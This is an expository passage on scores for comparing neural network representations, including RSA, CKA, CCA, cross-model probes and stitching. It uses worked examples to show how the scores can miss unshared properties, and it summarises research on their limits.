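Researchers also use single scores to compare whole networks, for example to test whether two networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar representations, or whether a vision model represents images as part of the brain does. The usual scores compare how each system arranges many inputs. Researchers can't just take the cosine between the two systems' vectors for an image, because the vectors usually have different numbers of dimensions, and no dimension of one corresponds to a particular dimension of the other. Properties that account for little of the variation barely affect the usual scores, a weakness they share with the cosine between two word vectors.

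### Two common scores

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with a set of *N* inputs, such as photographs. For each system, the researcher computes the distance between the responses to every pair of inputs, then checks how well the two lists of distances agree, usually with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho\big(d(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j),\;d(\mathbf{y}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

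Here **x**ᵢ and **y**ᵢ are the two systems' vectors for input *i*, and *d* is a distance formula the researcher chooses. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes using this method to compare brains with computational models, behaviour, and the brains of other species. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, for example, compares brain scans, electrical recordings and the layers of an image network by their responses to 24 objects, which gives 276 distances for each. A word-similarity benchmark uses almost the same procedure, with human ratings in place of the second list of distances.

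Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced the other common score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), for comparing networks. Let *X* be a table of the first network's vectors, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, after subtracting each column's mean. *Y* is the same for the second network. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

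where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Apart from a constant factor, *YᵀX* contains the covariance of every dimension of one network with every dimension of the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. It is also a cosine: if we list the dot products between all the inputs in each network, CKA is the cosine between the two lists.

Rotating a network's vectors or multiplying them all by the same number does not change CKA. Stretching some directions more than others does change it, as Kornblith and colleagues intended. They proved that a score unaffected by any invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish networks that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different starting points have similar strongest directions, so a score that ignored the relative strength of directions would discard something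 the networks have in common. CKA could match the corresponding layers of such networks where earlier scores failed.

### A missing property and a score of 0.99

Suppose each input has three yes-or-no properties, *a*, *b* and *c*, written as +1 or −1, and all combinations are equally common. The first network represents an input as (√0.9 *a*, √0.1 *b*) and the second as (√0.9 *a*, √0.1 *c*). In both networks, *a* accounts for 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% comes from *b* in the first network and from *c* in the second, and these two properties are independent.

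The covariance between the networks is 0.9 for their first dimensions and zero everywhere else, so the numerator of CKA is 0.9² = 0.81. Within each network, the variances are 0.9 and 0.1, so each factor in the denominator is √(0.81 + 0.01):

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{0.81}{\sqrt{0.82}\,\sqrt{0.82}}=\frac{0.81}{0.82}=0.988$$

A probe for *b* makes no errors on the first network and performs at chance on the second. This difference barely lowers CKA because CKA squares the variances, which gives *a* 81 times the weight of *b*. In a cosine between two words, *a* would count only nine times as much. If each network instead had ten small properties with 1% of the variance each, none of them shared, CKA would rise to 0.999 even though each network would lack the other's ten.

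The score can also drop when no information is missing. If the second network is (√0.9 *a*, √0.9 *b*), it differs from the first only in that its *b* part is three times as long. CKA is then 0.78, although the same probe for *b* works perfectly on both networks.

For the original pair of networks, RSA with straight-line distances and many inputs gives a score of 0.80. Ranks reflect only the order of the distances, so even a small difference in *b* affects the ranks when two inputs have the same *a*. Real responses contain noise and many other properties, which would often hide such a small difference.

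Both kinds of failure also occur in real networks. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) found that CKA failed to detect changes outside a representation's ten strongest directions. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) recounts a 2023 result by Davari and colleagues, who showed that one can push CKA to almost any value without materially changing what a network computes. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested many similarity scores on networks for graphs, text and images, and none did consistently well. In the examples the paper highlights, the correlation between CKA's results and differences in the networks' accuracy ranged from −0.06 to 0.36.

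### Agreement averaged over many tasks

The best defence of these scores is that they have a close mathematical connection to probes. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, start with a target **z**, which assigns a number to each of the *N* inputs, and look for weights **w** such that the readout *X***w** agrees with it. They choose the weights that maximise

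$$\frac1N\,\mathbf{z}^{\top}X\mathbf{w}-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,|\mathbf{w}|^2$$

where the second term penalises large weights. The solution is **w** = *Xᵀ***z**/(*N*λ), so the readout is *XXᵀ***z**/(*N*λ). The second network's readout for the same target is *YYᵀ***z**/(*N*λ), and the dot product of the two readouts measures their agreement. Now average this over random targets whose values have equal variance and are uncorrelated from one input to the next. The result is proportional to ‖*YᵀX*‖²_F, the numerator of CKA, and dividing by each network's agreement with itself gives CKA exactly.

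A high CKA therefore does say something about tasks: on average, the best readouts from the two networks agree. But "best" depends on the penalty. This one discourages large weights and gives no reward for matching the target's scale, so the readout for *b* in the first network is only a ninth as strong as the readout for *a*, and it contributes little to the average. An ordinary probe would use a larger weight to make up for the shorter vector part. Harvey and colleagues show that other penalties lead to other known scores. With ordinary regression, the result is the mean squared correlation from canonical correlation analysis (CCA). These are the values for the example, with ridge regression, which penalises both errors and large weights, in between:

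| Type of readout | One small property unshared | Ten small properties unshared |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights only (CKA) | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 0.1 | 0.764 | 0.907 |
| Ordinary regression (CCA) | 0.500 | 0.091 |

CCA is equivalent to CKA on whitened vectors, so it is sensitive to the missing properties but also amplifies noise. It is also one of the scores that become useless when the vectors have as many dimensions as there are inputs.

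An average over tasks cannot show which task fails, whatever the penalty. Harvey and colleagues therefore also derive the agreement for the best and the worst possible target. In the example, the unnormalised agreement is 0.81 for *a* and 0 for *b*. The worst case is of limited use when there are more inputs than dimensions, because some target is then always unrelated to everything in the first network, and the worst-case agreement is zero even for two identical networks.

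The random targets are also unlike most real tasks, because two photographs of cats are no more likely to get similar values than a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry. Harvey and colleagues discuss relaxing this assumption and suggest using a fixed set of targets that matter for the comparison. This would be similar to using a collection of targeted tests.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a stronger guarantee, that two representations containing exactly the same information about the input also contain the same information about every property the input determines. Equal information about one task does not imply equal information about the input, because two networks can discard different details that the task does not need. The guarantee does not apply to the example because a CKA of 0.988 falls short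 of exact equality.

Even identical representations leave some questions open. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) considers which training data will best prepare a model for a new task. Two tasks can have identical representations but different labels, and training then changes the output weights in unrelated directions. In one such test, choosing training data by representation similarity was right 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a method that also used the model's errors was right 66.7% of the time.

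Similarity between networks also does not show that they perform well. Umar and Laio's *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) compared networks using a score based on nearest neighbours and found that more similar networks did not necessarily make fewer errors on new data.

### The choice of inputs

A similarity score also depends on the inputs used, and Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much this matters for speech. They used RSA to compare 27 representations with the acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. This arrangement is independent of the models because it comes from two resonances of the vocal tract, which phoneticians have used to chart vowels since the 1950s. The median score across the languages was 0.900 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.854 for sound features computed without learning, and 0.502 for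 untrained networks.

Khaous and Wisniewski measured how far the pre-trained models are ahead of the unlearned features. For English, which has 28 vowel categories in their data, they repeatedly drew some of the categories at random and recalculated this gap. Two draws of five categories gave gaps that differed by 0.146 on average, whereas the effect they were trying to measure was 0.0545. When they limited the draws to sets about as spread out as the vowels of real languages, the difference was still twice the size of the effect. The average gap barely changed with the number of categories, differing by 0.005 between five and 28.

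However, the figure of 0.146 comes from the smallest sets, which have five vowels and so give RSA only ten distances to rank. Rankings of the representations are more stable with larger sets. The rankings of the 27 representations from two draws of 14 categories had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.54 for draws of five. Small sets matter in practice because Spanish, Mandarin and Polish each have about five vowels in the data.

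The number of input categories also affects the scores. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Coarse categories make weak models look better, presumably because they remove distinctions those models miss.

The choice of score made less difference. Khaous and Wisniewski also tried CKA and Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. The three scores ranked the 27 representations similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, though the agreement was weaker without the untrained networks and other controls. Rankings of models also mostly stayed the same when the procedure changed, but rankings of languages did not. Changing the distance formula alone reduced the correlation between two rankings of the languages to 0.43.

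### Neurons with different jobs

A critique from neuroscience concerns how the individual neurons divide up the work. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks to recognise handwritten digits. One group of 20 had an additional training goal that made neurons with the same preferred digit respond alike, which turned them into specialists. The other 20 were trained normally. Both groups recognised about 98.5% of the digits. The first four rows of the table give each group's similarity to normally trained networks:

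| Measure | Normal training | Specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of the neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The fourth measure treats each neuron as a point, positioned by its responses, and compares the shapes of the resulting point clouds. It fell by almost half, while the standard scores did not change significantly. Bertram and colleagues conclude that two networks can have the same scores but work differently inside.

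The conclusion is right, but it follows partly from how the scores are defined. Rotating a network's vectors can turn specialised neurons into neurons with mixed responses, and CKA is designed to ignore rotations. A linear probe can also adapt to any rotation, so replacing CKA with probes would not reveal this change. The test of the new measure was also easy, because the extra training goal directly changed the property being measured.

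Bertram and colleagues' recordings from mice are more relevant to what information a representation contains. In the retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough to bring RSA and CKA close to their maximum. They then compared subsets spread across all kinds of neurons with subsets concentrated on a few kinds. The correlation-based scores stayed high for nearly all the datasets. But for responses to striped patterns in one part of the visual cortex, a nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy fell from 0.80 with the spread subset to 0.20 with the concentrated one. The concentrated subset had evidently lost something that the classifier used, and the scores did not reflect the loss. Bertram and colleagues still consider the scores informative about how well one can read out a population's responses to a given set of inputs.

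Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure matters less when networks have to solve hard tasks with only as many neurons as they need. They prove that if an exact linear map connects two networks in two successive layers, and the task uses every neuron's nonlinearity, then the individual neurons must also match. This is because a common type of neuron switches on at a threshold, which leaves a kink in its output that a linear map cannot remove. Recognising digits is an easy task, so the theorem does not conflict with Bertram and colleagues' experiment. The theorem also assumes an exact linear map, which a high CKA does not guarantee. In the example with a CKA of 0.988, no map of any kind can recover *b* from the second network.

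### Applying one network's probe to another

A cross-model probe tests a single property instead of averaging over many. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* to investigate why language models trained by reinforcement learning to reason do not make better embedding models. On the multilingual version of MTEB, embedding models built from the reasoning models scored within 0.2 points of those built from the original models.

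A linear probe was trained on one model's vectors to recognise the topic of news articles, then applied unchanged to another model's vectors. It transferred well between a model and a version that had undergone long reinforcement learning, but less well when the second model had instead learned from worked examples of reasoning. CKA showed the same contrast. Even after reinforcement learning, however, only about two thirds of a vector's ten nearest neighbours were the same, so the local arrangement had changed, although the same probe could still identify the topic.

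Chan and colleagues describe this kind of probe as abstracting from most of the geometry, but in one respect it is stricter than CKA. The frozen weights work only if the second model keeps the property in the same dimensions. The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose we train a probe for *b* on the first network, (√0.9 *a*, √0.1 *b*), and apply it to three possible second networks:

| Second network | CKA | Frozen probe for *b* | New probe for *b* |
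|---|---|---|---|
| (√0.9 *a*, √0.1 *c*) | 0.988 | guesses | guesses |
| (√0.9 *a*, √0.9 *b*) | 0.78 | no errors | no errors |
| (√0.1 *b*, √0.9 *a*) | 1 | guesses | no errors |

In the first row, both probes perform at chance because *b* is missing from the second network. In the third row, *b* has only moved to another dimension, and a new probe finds it. The frozen probe fails in both cases, so it is worth training a new one as well to tell them apart. Frozen probes suit comparisons between a model and its fine-tuned versions, as in Tsatsos's tests of safety probes, but they can't be used to compare a network with a brain.

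If two networks' vectors have different dimensions, researchers can learn a map from one network's vectors to the other's, a method known as stitching. The second network's output layer then performs the task on the mapped vectors. Almudévar and Ortega divide the resulting accuracy by the second network's normal accuracy, repeat the test in the opposite direction, and keep the lower ratio. Both directions are necessary because a network can discard information from one layer to the next. The earlier layer then maps perfectly onto the later one, but no map in the other direction can restore the lost information. For the first pair of networks in the table, stitching works in both directions if the task is to recognise *a*, but if the task is to recognise *b*, mapping the second network's vectors into the first reduces accuracy to chance.
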